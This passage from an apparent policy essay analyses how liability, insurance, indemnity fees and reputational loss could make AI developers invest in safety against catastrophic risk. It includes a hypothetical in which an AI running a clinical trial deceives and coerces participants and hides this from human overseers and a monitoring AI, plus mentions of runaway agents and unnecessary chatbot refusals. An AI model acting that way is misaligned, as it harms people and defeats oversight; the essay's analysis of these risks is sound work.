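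Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of that year's premiums in claims. This profit shows that insurers charged enough overall and excluded enough of the worst losses. It doesn't show that anyone's security improved, and Trout concedes that it is weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers.

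He has a better argument for crude pricing, which is that a premium that rises with a company's size makes the company pay more for expanding a risky activity, even though it ignores how careful the company is. Negligence law does this poorly. But the insurer charges only for damages it expects to pay, so if courts excuse the harm that remains after reasonable care, as in the banking example, the premium will leave that harm out too.

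Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case about ordinary deployers, whose policies are too small to justify much inspection. An insurer could still require a few simple precautions from every shop, such as having a person check what the bot tells customers about gas. These precautions would be worthwhile even if the insurer could not tell riskier shops from safer ones.

### Trout's case for compulsory catastrophe cover

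Trout agrees that a badly designed scheme would achieve little. His example is a law that requires many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI harm, but lets insurers add exclusions. Insurers would compete to sell cheap policies, wait to learn the risk from claims, and exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would buy their policies from captives, insurance companies they own.

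He proposes instead that the law apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance, without the usual exclusions, such as those for infrastructure failure or biological weapons. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating, and captive insurers would not qualify.

Insurers would be reluctant to sell such policies. They told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, far more than the 0.3% to 3% that technology companies typically pay for professional liability. He expects nobody would offer cover above $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers didn't. The nuclear industry has both mutuals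 and pools.

Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, which Trout counts as an advantage. Because a single claim might ruin it, the insurer would have to study the models in advance instead of waiting for claims data. A developer could not avoid a demanding audit by switching to a laxer insurer, and a mutual could borrow engineers from its members. These two points address much of the argument from cyber insurance, where insurers feared losing customers and had few experts of their own.

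Compulsory insurance does not solve the pricing problem. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well when they know they are covering them, but badly when they haven't thought of them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. A compulsory scheme would at least make insurers think about the dangers it named, but it would help less with dangers nobody had thought to include.

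The amount of cover also matters. The earlier developer, with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion catastrophe, chose the basic safety regime because the advanced one pays for itself only if at least $8 billion is at stake. A $2 billion policy with a premium that reflected the risk would in effect raise its stake to $7 billion, so it would still choose the basic regime. It would need over $3 billion of cover to choose the advanced regime and over $32.5 billion to choose the comprehensive one, which is more than the $20 billion that Trout considers the limit of commercial insurance.

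In this example, a $2 billion policy improves safety only if the insurer makes the advanced regime a condition of cover. Adopting that regime would cost the developer $40 million and save the insurer an average of $10 million. An insurer that looked only at averages would therefore rather charge the higher premium than require the regime, though one that feared bankruptcy might require it. Moral hazard is hardly a concern, because a catastrophe would still cost the developer's owners everything they have in the company.

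AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as an alternative. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their investment if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. A regulator could make such bonds a condition of a licence. The fund would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, which would solve one problem with liability. But scattered investors are less likely than a specialist insurer to inspect a model, so the bonds would influence safety mainly through their price.

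A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance or issue bonds would be an AI statute, so it lies outside what liability and reputation can do alone. A mutual insurer that developers joined voluntarily would not need such a statute. Trout says the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law, already shields insurers from much of antitrust law, although a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. But he also observes that overconfident companies buy too little insurance, so the developers who most underestimate the danger would have the least interest in joining.

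## Catastrophic risks that damages cannot reach

A few AI developers could now pay for a disaster that cost tens of billions of dollars, but none could pay for one that cost $10 trillion. That is about 50 times Anthropic's cash and 500 times what Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States even more. A small chance of a very large loss is called a tail risk, and money is only part of the problem with the worst ones. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no plaintiff, and *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) points out that a catastrophe might also leave no working legal system in which to sue.

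Courts would also decline to impose liability for some indirect causes of catastrophe. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a dangerous system. Meta's decision to publish would be one cause of the resulting harm, but no court would make Meta pay for it.

A pending lawsuit can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer awaiting judgment for more harm than it can pay for. Like the debt-laden start-up in the earlier example, it has little to lose by racing to build a more powerful model. He thinks a negligence rule may weaken this effect, because a developer that plans to tell a jury it was careful has a reason not to look reckless in the meantime.

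### No accident record to price from

Charging a company for a tail risk requires knowing how likely the disaster is. Car insurers can count crashes, but AI has caused no trillion-dollar disaster, and years without one provide little evidence of how likely it is. If the chance of disaster were 26% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of going ten years without one, so ten disaster-free years rule out only annual chances above about 26%. Ruling out everything above 0.001% by the same standard would take about 300,000 years, and the models change every few months.

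Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. Spread evenly over a century, 5% is about 0.05% a year. A company that put the annual risk at 0.05% would see reason to spend fifty times as much on prevention as one that put it at 0.001%, and neither could prove the other wrong. Trout expects the probabilities to stay very uncertain for some time.

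### Preventing the failures that people sue over

Suppose the earlier developer with $5 billion in assets has $20 million to spend on safety this year. It could improve how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, which would prevent $30 million of expected harm and save the developer the same amount in damages. Or it could build better containment for its agents, which would halve a 0.001% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Containment would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $25,000, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion.

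The changes that followed the chatbot lawsuits fit this pattern. Parental controls and age estimates may protect teenagers, but they don't keep an agent inside its test environment. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways of preventing ordinary injuries might do little to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Some precautions help with both, since a monitor that catches an agent stealing $10,000 might also catch one attacking a power grid.

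### Charging the catastrophe to smaller accidents

Weil wants developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

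That sum is right only if some such incident was bound to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer could have expected to pay only a tenth of the $2 billion, so the award would have to be ten times as large.

If a developer's models have a 0.001% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If a related accident, small enough for the developer to pay for, happens in 10% of years, courts would have to add $1 billion in damages each time to cover that expected harm. The table shows how much that figure depends on the two probabilities.

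| Yearly chance of the disaster | Extra damages if a related accident happens in 10% of years | If it happens in 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.001% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | $100 billion |

Nobody can measure the probability in the left-hand column. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. Multiplying a 2% chance of the first by a 0.05% chance of the second, for example, gives the 0.001% used above. If both estimates were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the award would be off by a factor of nine, which is nearly the difference between one row of the table and the next.

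Weil answers that regulators must guess at the same probabilities, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. But he also says the jury must judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time, and may use the accident only to choose which dangers to examine, which shrinks its advantage. A regulator can also require a cheap precaution without knowing whether the risk is 0.001% or 0.01%, a difference that changes an award tenfold.

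The award should also depend on whether the same precautions reduce both dangers. Weil's formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA). N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages and CT is the expected total of such damages, so CP ÷ CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all injuries the company could pay for. In the clinical trial, a 1% share of $2 billion gives $20 million when EP equals EA. If EP were 0.2 and EA were 0.5, the award would fall to $8 million.

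The formula is meant to keep developers from saving on punitive damages by reducing only the related accidents, but a developer with limited assets can still do so. Suppose the developer in the $1 billion example installs a filter that prevents nine in ten of these accidents and leaves the disaster just as likely. Accidents now happen in 1% of years, so the formula raises punitive damages to $10 billion per accident, which should keep the expected bill at $100 million a year. But the developer has only $5 billion to lose, so its expected bill falls to $50 million a year.

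Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few of these warning shots. Runaway agents already cause them. The attack on Hugging Face is close to what he has in mind, but Hugging Face might not be able to use the scheme. Its losses were mostly financial, and plaintiffs generally need a valid claim for ordinary damages before they can ask for punitive ones. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon may cause a catastrophe with no smaller accident first.

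Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such awards would lead developers to take much care even where they applied. The awards would be so erratic that a developer might consider it safer to invest in a strong legal team than in safety measures. Settling quietly could cost even less. A trial participant with a $100,000 injury might accept $2 million now, and the developer would then pay a tenth of what it would owe under the formula.

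### What the Constitution allows

Punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. State courts developed that requirement and could drop it. The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution is harder to avoid, because the Supreme Court uses it to strike down punitive awards it finds grossly excessive.

Weil's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to try to reduce the royalties it owed. The jury awarded $19,000 in actual damages and $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much, and the Court let the award stand. Three of the nine justices, in the lead opinion, said a jury may consider the harm that the conduct could have done. They quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and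 breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. An escaped agent that does minor damage is much like that case. But the oil company's bad faith counted heavily against it, and most AI developers will not have acted in bad faith.

Later decisions are less helpful to Weil. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. At nine to one, the participants in the clinical trial would get $90 million between them, 4.5% of the $2 billion. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. It added that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Nearly all the victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would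 be outside the case.

Weil could reply that the damages he proposes put a price on a risk and don't punish anyone for past harm to strangers. That is a fair description of the proposal, but the Court would have to accept it, because a legislature could abolish the malice requirement by statute but could not override the constitutional limit that way.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. It copies the state guaranty funds through which American insurers cover claims against a failed member. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue.

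The scheme gives developers a strong reason to watch one another. The $5 billion developer in the earlier example chose the basic safety regime, which left a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. Its rivals would now owe the other $195 billion if it happened. Moving to the comprehensive regime would cut the chance to 0.1% and reduce the rivals' expected bill by about $1.76 billion. The move would cost the developer only $145 million after its own savings, so the rivals would gain by paying for it.

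Friedman expects developers to agree on audits and minimum safety practices, and to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. A developer now gains little from research that competitors can copy, but under his scheme it would want competitors to use its research. Developers might also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

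Sharing the bill with rivals could make a developer less careful, so Friedman proposes that the rivals pay nothing until the developer at fault has lost everything it has. But he worries that bankruptcy might scatter the staff of a company close to a safety breakthrough or deliver its technology to someone worse, so he also considers lower thresholds. These could do real damage, because if the rivals took over after the first $1 billion, even the basic regime would save the $5 billion developer only the $10 million it cost.

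The formula for dividing the costs among developers is weaker. It uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than its care, so a large, careful developer would owe more than a small, reckless one. Friedman says safer companies would owe less, but that requires someone to assess their safety directly.

Developers who share liability could also protect themselves in worse ways than improving safety. They would all have a reason to help fund the defence when one of them was sued, and to keep quiet about a danger they had found in a competitor's model. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme does little if courts rarely hold developers liable. Safety agreements between competitors could also turn into a cartel that keeps newcomers out, especially if the statute exempted these agreements from antitrust law, as he suggests.

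Even if AI companies shared liability, they could pay no more than their combined wealth. That might cover a $200 billion catastrophe, but it would not cover a $10 trillion one, especially if the disaster destroyed the value of every AI company at once.

### The nuclear model

The United States has dealt with a similar problem since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures for 2025. The owners of each site must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion altogether. A possible 5% surcharge and the site's own insurance bring the total to just over $16 billion. The owners' liability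 ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

A $10 billion accident would therefore use up the $500 million policy and cost the owners $100 million per reactor. The scheme has never paid out close to that much. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and began giving evacuated families money for living expenses without waiting for a court to assign blame.

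Insurance for a nuclear site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22% of the cover. The insurers who spoke to Trout wanted 6% to 10% of the cover for AI catastrophes. Part of the gap is probably because insurers have more experience with reactors. The 95 reactors together add almost a century of operating experience every year, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

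Van der Merwe and colleagues have suggested the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that the Act makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. It moves the worst losses onto the public, which is workable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a plant safe. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the tail risk.

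How much deterrence a cap would sacrifice depends on the developer's wealth. A $16 billion cap changes nothing for a company with $5 billion, which could never have paid more than that anyway. But in the earlier example, a company with $200 billion would choose the comprehensive regime if its liability were uncapped, and the advanced one if it could lose only $16 billion. The nuclear scheme weakens the incentive further by splitting the excess equally among reactor owners. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay the same $100 million as the owner of a well-run one, though it would also lose its plant. Weil's objection seems right for the richest AI developers, but for the others, compulsory cover and a shared pool would at least get victims some money.

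### A fee paid in advance

Trout would keep the government as the insurer of last resort but charge developers for the risk. For each training run, anyone training a model above a certain size would pay an indemnity fee equal to the expected cost of the disasters the model might cause. The developer with the basic regime would pay $2 billion for its 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. With the comprehensive regime it would pay $200 million, so spending the extra $190 million on safety would save it money.

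A fee that developers pay in advance for the risk they create does not require a related accident, a plaintiff or a solvent defendant. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against an existential disaster, since no one could pay afterwards. But the fee would already have given the developer a reason to reduce the risk.

A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts would be surveyed regularly on how likely each one is. Trout would include developers in the survey because they know the most, and would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the others to choose a high estimate and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, respondents do best by answering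 honestly as long as they expect most others to do so.

A developer would still be tempted to understate the danger to lower its own fee. Trout would ignore its answers when setting that fee, but the developer might then be tempted to exaggerate the danger from its competitors. He would fine collusion heavily and make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers. Even if everyone answers honestly, the method can only reveal what they believe, so it can't establish whether the risk is 0.001% or 0.05% if nobody knows.

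Another problem is that Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, and his sample survey question is about the likelihood of a disaster at a given amount of it. Two developers with equally large models could then pay the same fee even if one was far more careful. Trout makes the same complaint about nuclear indemnity fees, which were a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. He does mention individual fees, which the scheme probably needs.

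He would spend the money on safety research, matching developers' contributions by a formula that favours projects with many backers. The government would add $12 million to a project if four developers gave $1 million each, but nothing if a single developer gave the whole $4 million.

### What judges could do without a legislature

Weil's punitive damages are the only one of these schemes that courts could adopt without legislation. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also lists strict liability and a broader idea of foreseeable harm as changes that judges could make. Weil leaves compulsory insurance to legislatures, along with any rule sending part of the punitive damages to a safety fund. Friedman's scheme needs a statute too, because a court can't bill a company for a disaster that the company had no part in. Judges also can't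 set up a national insurance pool, cap an industry's liability or collect fees from companies that nobody has sued.

Legislatures could also strengthen ordinary liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, bar forced arbitration and void contracts that pass their losses to others. The bill would help victims win their cases, but not collect from a bankrupt company. Ramakrishnan suggests making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent auditors. Directors' personal wealth would cover very little of the damages, but the fear of losing it might lead them to hire auditors. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

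Even Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, would rather have legislators enact it than wait for judges. Courts can announce a rule only by deciding a case, but developers must expect to pay before liability makes them careful. Without a statute, a developer choosing its precautions today would have to expect state judges to abandon the malice requirement and the Supreme Court to uphold awards hundreds of times larger than the injury. Trout says that abandoning the malice requirement would affect all of tort law.

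## When loss of reputation disciplines a company

A scandal can cost a company far more in lost business than in fines, or almost nothing beyond the fines, depending largely on who was hurt.

### From an accident to lost business

The camping-stove shop loses a customer over its bot only if the customer hears about the fire, blames the shop, cares enough to leave, and knows of another shop that suits them. If 40% of customers hear about the fire, half of those blame the shop instead of the stove's manufacturer, half of those care enough to leave, and 80% of those have a good alternative, the shop loses 8% of its customers. The AI developer probably loses none of them, since few people buying a stove know whose model is behind the bot, but the shop does know and can change supplier.

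People care most about an accident when it could have happened to them. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but the company's customers get the same metal plating as before. A few customers may leave on principle, but they have no selfish reason to. A company that cheats its customers or suppliers, by contrast, gives each of them a reason to expect worse treatment next time. Employees are in a similar position, so a developer that its researchers consider reckless may have to pay more to keep them.

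With some AI products, the harm to outsiders is what the customer wants. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualised images. Most of the women were not users of the tool, and the users were getting what they had asked for. xAI first restricted image generation on its social network to paying subscribers. It blocked such edits of real people only after several governments intervened.

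### What shareholders lose over fraud and pollution

Economists estimate reputational losses with event studies, which compare a company's share price after bad news with the price expected from the rest of the market's movements. Suppose a company worth $2 billion falls 4% on a day when it should have risen 1%. The news has cost shareholders about $100 million. If investors expect $10 million in fines and damages, the other $90 million counts as lost reputation. That remainder can also include lost profits from a practice the company now has to stop.

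*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) examined 132 cases of alleged or proven fraud between 1978 and 1987. Shareholders lost an average of $60.8 million when the press reported a fraud against private parties, according to the University of Washington, where Karpoff taught. Fines, restitution and other legal costs explained only 5.5% of that loss. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a later study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, covered 585 companies that American regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. It attributes 8.8% of shareholders' losses to expected legal penalties, 66.6% to reputation, and the rest to the share price correcting for the false accounts.

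For pollution, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies' losses were about the same size as their legal penalties. The following figures come from Mirova's summary of the paper. The sample covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Where the size of the penalty is known, it averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the shares had lost only 0.62%. When cases that first became public at settlement are excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

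Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and on more recent cases, and got the same result with both. They also found that penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies paying them. The legal threat to polluters had therefore weakened, and reputational losses had not made up for it.

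Fraud and pollution differ in other ways besides whom they hurt, so a comparison within one industry is more convincing. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines 341 British enforcement cases from 2001 to 2011. At the time, British regulators announced a case only after finishing it, with the penalty announced the same day, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Investors therefore learned nearly everything at once, whereas details of American cases emerge over years. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but share prices did not react when it had hurt outsiders, such as the victims of money laundering.

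In the fraud studies, the reputational loss was several times the legal penalties. That is a far larger ratio than the banking example required, where a reputational loss of about a third of the damages was enough to make the company buy the monitoring system. Reputation could therefore easily make up for weak liability if the agent empties the accounts of the company's own customers, but the British study suggests that it would add nothing if the victims are strangers at another bank.

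An AI accident may damage a company's reputation less than fraud would, though, because customers can forgive a mistake more easily than a lie. Armour and colleagues found smaller reputational losses at larger companies, which is discouraging because the leading developers are large. They also cite a study of a broad sample of corporate lawsuits that found smaller losses than earlier work, possibly because it included less serious cases.

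A low chance of discovery weakens the threat of a lost reputation, as it does the threat of damages. If a company thinks it has a nine in ten chance of hiding a scandal that would cost it ten times the fine, the expected cost is only equal to the fine. Karpoff told the university that the value of a good reputation prevents fraud better than tighter regulation does. His example was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 when its trading partners stopped trusting it. But the prospect of losing that trust had not kept Enron's executives honest, and Karpoff also said that they had underestimated what their reputation was worth.

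### What AI failures do to share prices

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) reports an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The companies lost value, with larger losses for small firms and in more recent years. Inaccuracy cost shareholders the most, followed by safety failures, privacy breaches, and unfairness. That order roughly fits the theory, since an inaccurate answer hurts the customer who asked for it, while an unfair hiring tool hurts applicants who never bought anything. The drop in share price also includes expected legal costs, so it overstates the reputational loss.

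*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a larger average loss, 21%, but it covers only five companies. The average would be the same if one had lost 85% and the others 5% each, so it is weak evidence about a typical bank.

Data breaches are a similar kind of failure with a larger sample, and the results are mixed. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* finds no significant effect across the market between 2012 and 2022, after correcting for extra volatility around the incidents and for shares that move together. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, find that the market reacts worse when the company is one that people expect to protect their privacy. These findings could both be right if investors react strongly to only a few breaches.

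Investors may also react to the risk of accidents before any happen. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studies American companies outside the technology sector after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Over the following two weeks, shares in the fifth of companies with the worst ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings lost 2.9% relative to expectations, while shares in the best-rated fifth gained 1.0%. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. Options that pay out in a crash also became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social ratings, while analysts' profit forecasts hardly changed. Investors seemed to fear rare, large losses more than lower everyday profits.

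If that is right, a careless deployer pays more for capital before anything goes wrong, and so faces early pressure that courts are too slow to provide. But an ESG rating is a crude measure of how carefully a company uses AI, and the losses investors feared would include lawsuits and fines. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), based on 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles, concludes that the market prices some kinds of AI risk and not others. One of its measures mostly follows news about governance and regulation, so it may reflect investors' expectations about government action more than about accidents.

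Companies say they are worried about the risks of AI. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a material risk in their annual filings that year. The law firm Jones Walker adds that 38% mentioned damage to their reputation, more than any other AI risk. But a warning in a filing is easy to include, and it can protect a company from shareholder lawsuits if something goes wrong.

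The risks that companies leave out of their filings are more revealing. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. US securities law requires these companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

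Deepfake scams are a useful test because their victims are identifiable and lose money. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of fraud and scam incidents. The victims of a scam advertisement on Facebook are often Facebook users, but Facebook's paying customers are advertisers. Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell whether undisclosed harms cost the companies anything. They think harms to society are more likely to have cost nothing, since few individuals could sue over them. Even when a harm does cost one of the largest companies money, the amount may be too small for investors to notice.

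### OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI after their failures

OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI were all private when the failures described here happened, so they had no daily share price to use in an event study. The remaining evidence of reputational loss is user counts, contracts and the valuations investors agree on every few months.

OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August, a gain of about 50 million a month. Adam Raine's parents sued the company at the end of August, and newspapers around the world covered the case. By early October OpenAI reported 800 million users, so growth had continued at about the same rate. It then slowed to about 20 million a month, reaching 900 million users in late February 2026. Competition from Google's Gemini, which was improving quickly, may also have slowed growth, and a product that already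 reaches a tenth of humanity can't keep growing at the same speed. There was no mass departure after the lawsuit, but the figures are too rounded to show whether ChatGPT lost a few million users, such as teenagers whose parents had read about the case.

Valuations are even less informative. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion in October 2025. If the Raine case had cost the company $5 billion in future business, nobody could have seen the loss in those numbers.

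In July 2025, after xAI had instructed Grok to be less politically correct, the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. *Wired* later reported that a federal purchasing agency had dropped a planned deal with xAI because of the posts. But within a week of them, the Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The purchasing agency signed its own deal in September, so xAI lost that customer for about two months. In January 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, although investors had probably committed the money earlier.

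Departures are just as hard to interpret. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X, the social network that xAI owns, the day after Grok's posts about Hitler, but *The New York Times* reported that she had been discussing her exit before the posts appeared. Some of xAI's founders had also left before that summer, so later departures may only continue an existing trend.

Press reports put Character.AI at about 20 million monthly users when Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, and again a year later. The publicity evidently didn't drive most users away, though it may have stopped the platform from growing. The company's later bankruptcy is weak evidence of reputational damage, given the other causes the company named.

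The clearest sign of users leaving followed a military deal rather than an accident. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the American military just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT's app roughly quadrupled in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Most of these people had no reason to fear for their own safety, so customers do sometimes act on behalf of others. But OpenAI was famous, the story was simple, and users could switch to a free alternative within a minute.

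### Who can switch, and what buyers can see

Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners can switch to another in a minute. A software company that buys access to a model may need to change only a few lines of code to switch, but it then has to check that its product still works. A bank that has spent a year getting an agent through its own risk controls will tolerate many problems before starting again with another. People who have grown attached to a chatbot, as some did to GPT-4o, may not want to leave even if it harms them.

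Easy switching can favour the less safe company. A user notices immediately when a chatbot refuses to answer a medical question, and can switch to one that will, but doesn't see the injury the refusal may have prevented. If 1,000 users leave over unnecessary refusals for every one who leaves over a dangerous answer, competition for users will push a developer toward answering more questions.

Buyers also can't tell from their own experience how safe a model is. In the earlier example, one model seriously injures one user per million conversations and the other injures six. A shop whose bot handles 100,000 conversations a year would have about a 90% chance of an injury-free year with the safer model and 55% with the more dangerous one. Most shops would therefore see no difference, and by the time they saw one, the developer would have replaced the model.

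In the economic models that Trout reviews, a company's reputation can partly make up for customers' lack of information about its safety, but less so as the number of competitors grows. If buyers can observe safety and see the products as close substitutes, companies may compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it. Few AI developers seem close to overspending on safety.

### One company's accident, everybody's business

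After a serious accident, the public may blame AI in general. Trout calls this possibility an AI Three Mile Island. It gives each developer less reason to prevent such an accident, because its competitors would bear much of the loss.

Imagine five developers of equal size. A disaster caused by any of them would frighten customers away from AI and cost each developer $20 billion. One of them could spend $50 million to cut its own chance of causing the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save the industry $100 million on average but the developer only $20 million, so it declines. With ten developers sharing the same total loss, the developer would save only $10 million.

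The result changes if customers can tell the companies apart. Suppose they abandon only the developer at fault, which loses $60 billion, while its rivals pick up most of the business. The precaution now saves the developer $60 million in expected losses, so the developer takes it. A company in trouble therefore gains by spreading the blame. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major lab faces the same challenge. It may have been right, but a public that accepts this has less reason to prefer a more careful lab.

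Share prices could help show which of these happens, if researchers choose the right comparison. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one company often moves the shares of others, and discusses Intel and its rival AMD. If AMD rises on bad news about Intel, measuring Intel against an index that includes AMD makes Intel's loss look too large. When companies share a reputation, comparing one with its rivals can make its loss look too small. For example, if a disaster cost the developer at fault 6% of its value and its rivals 4%, the comparison would show a loss of only 2%.

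A shared reputation gives developers a reason to police one another. They could agree on tests, publish the results, and refuse to vouch for a company that skipped the tests. But each would prefer that the others pay for the work, and a reckless newcomer with no existing business to lose has little reason to join.

### Customers who audit, and developers who sell safety

Reputation should work best on developers that sell to large organisations. A bank can test several models before it buys one, demand an independent audit, and write safety requirements into the contract. It also has enough data to notice differences that a shop can't. Over 50 million conversations, the two models above would injure about 50 and 300 people respectively, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

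A large customer can even pass on pressure from people who have never heard of the developer. If a court makes the bank pay when its agent empties a stranger's account, the bank has a reason to choose a safer model next time. But this pressure depends on the bank being liable for the stranger's loss. Just as the electroplating company's customers had no reason to ask about harm to fish, a bank excused by the law has no reason to ask about harm to strangers.

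Independent testing can also make safety visible to everyone. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that AI companies reduced the gaps in their face-analysis software's error rates after an independent audit published them. The software had made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Most of the people it misjudged had not bought it, so this is good evidence that embarrassment can protect people who aren't customers too. But the flaw was unusually easy to measure and to explain in a headline, and the companies could fix it by improving the product they were selling. American car insurers fund a permanent institute that does something similar by crash-testing cars and publishing ratings.

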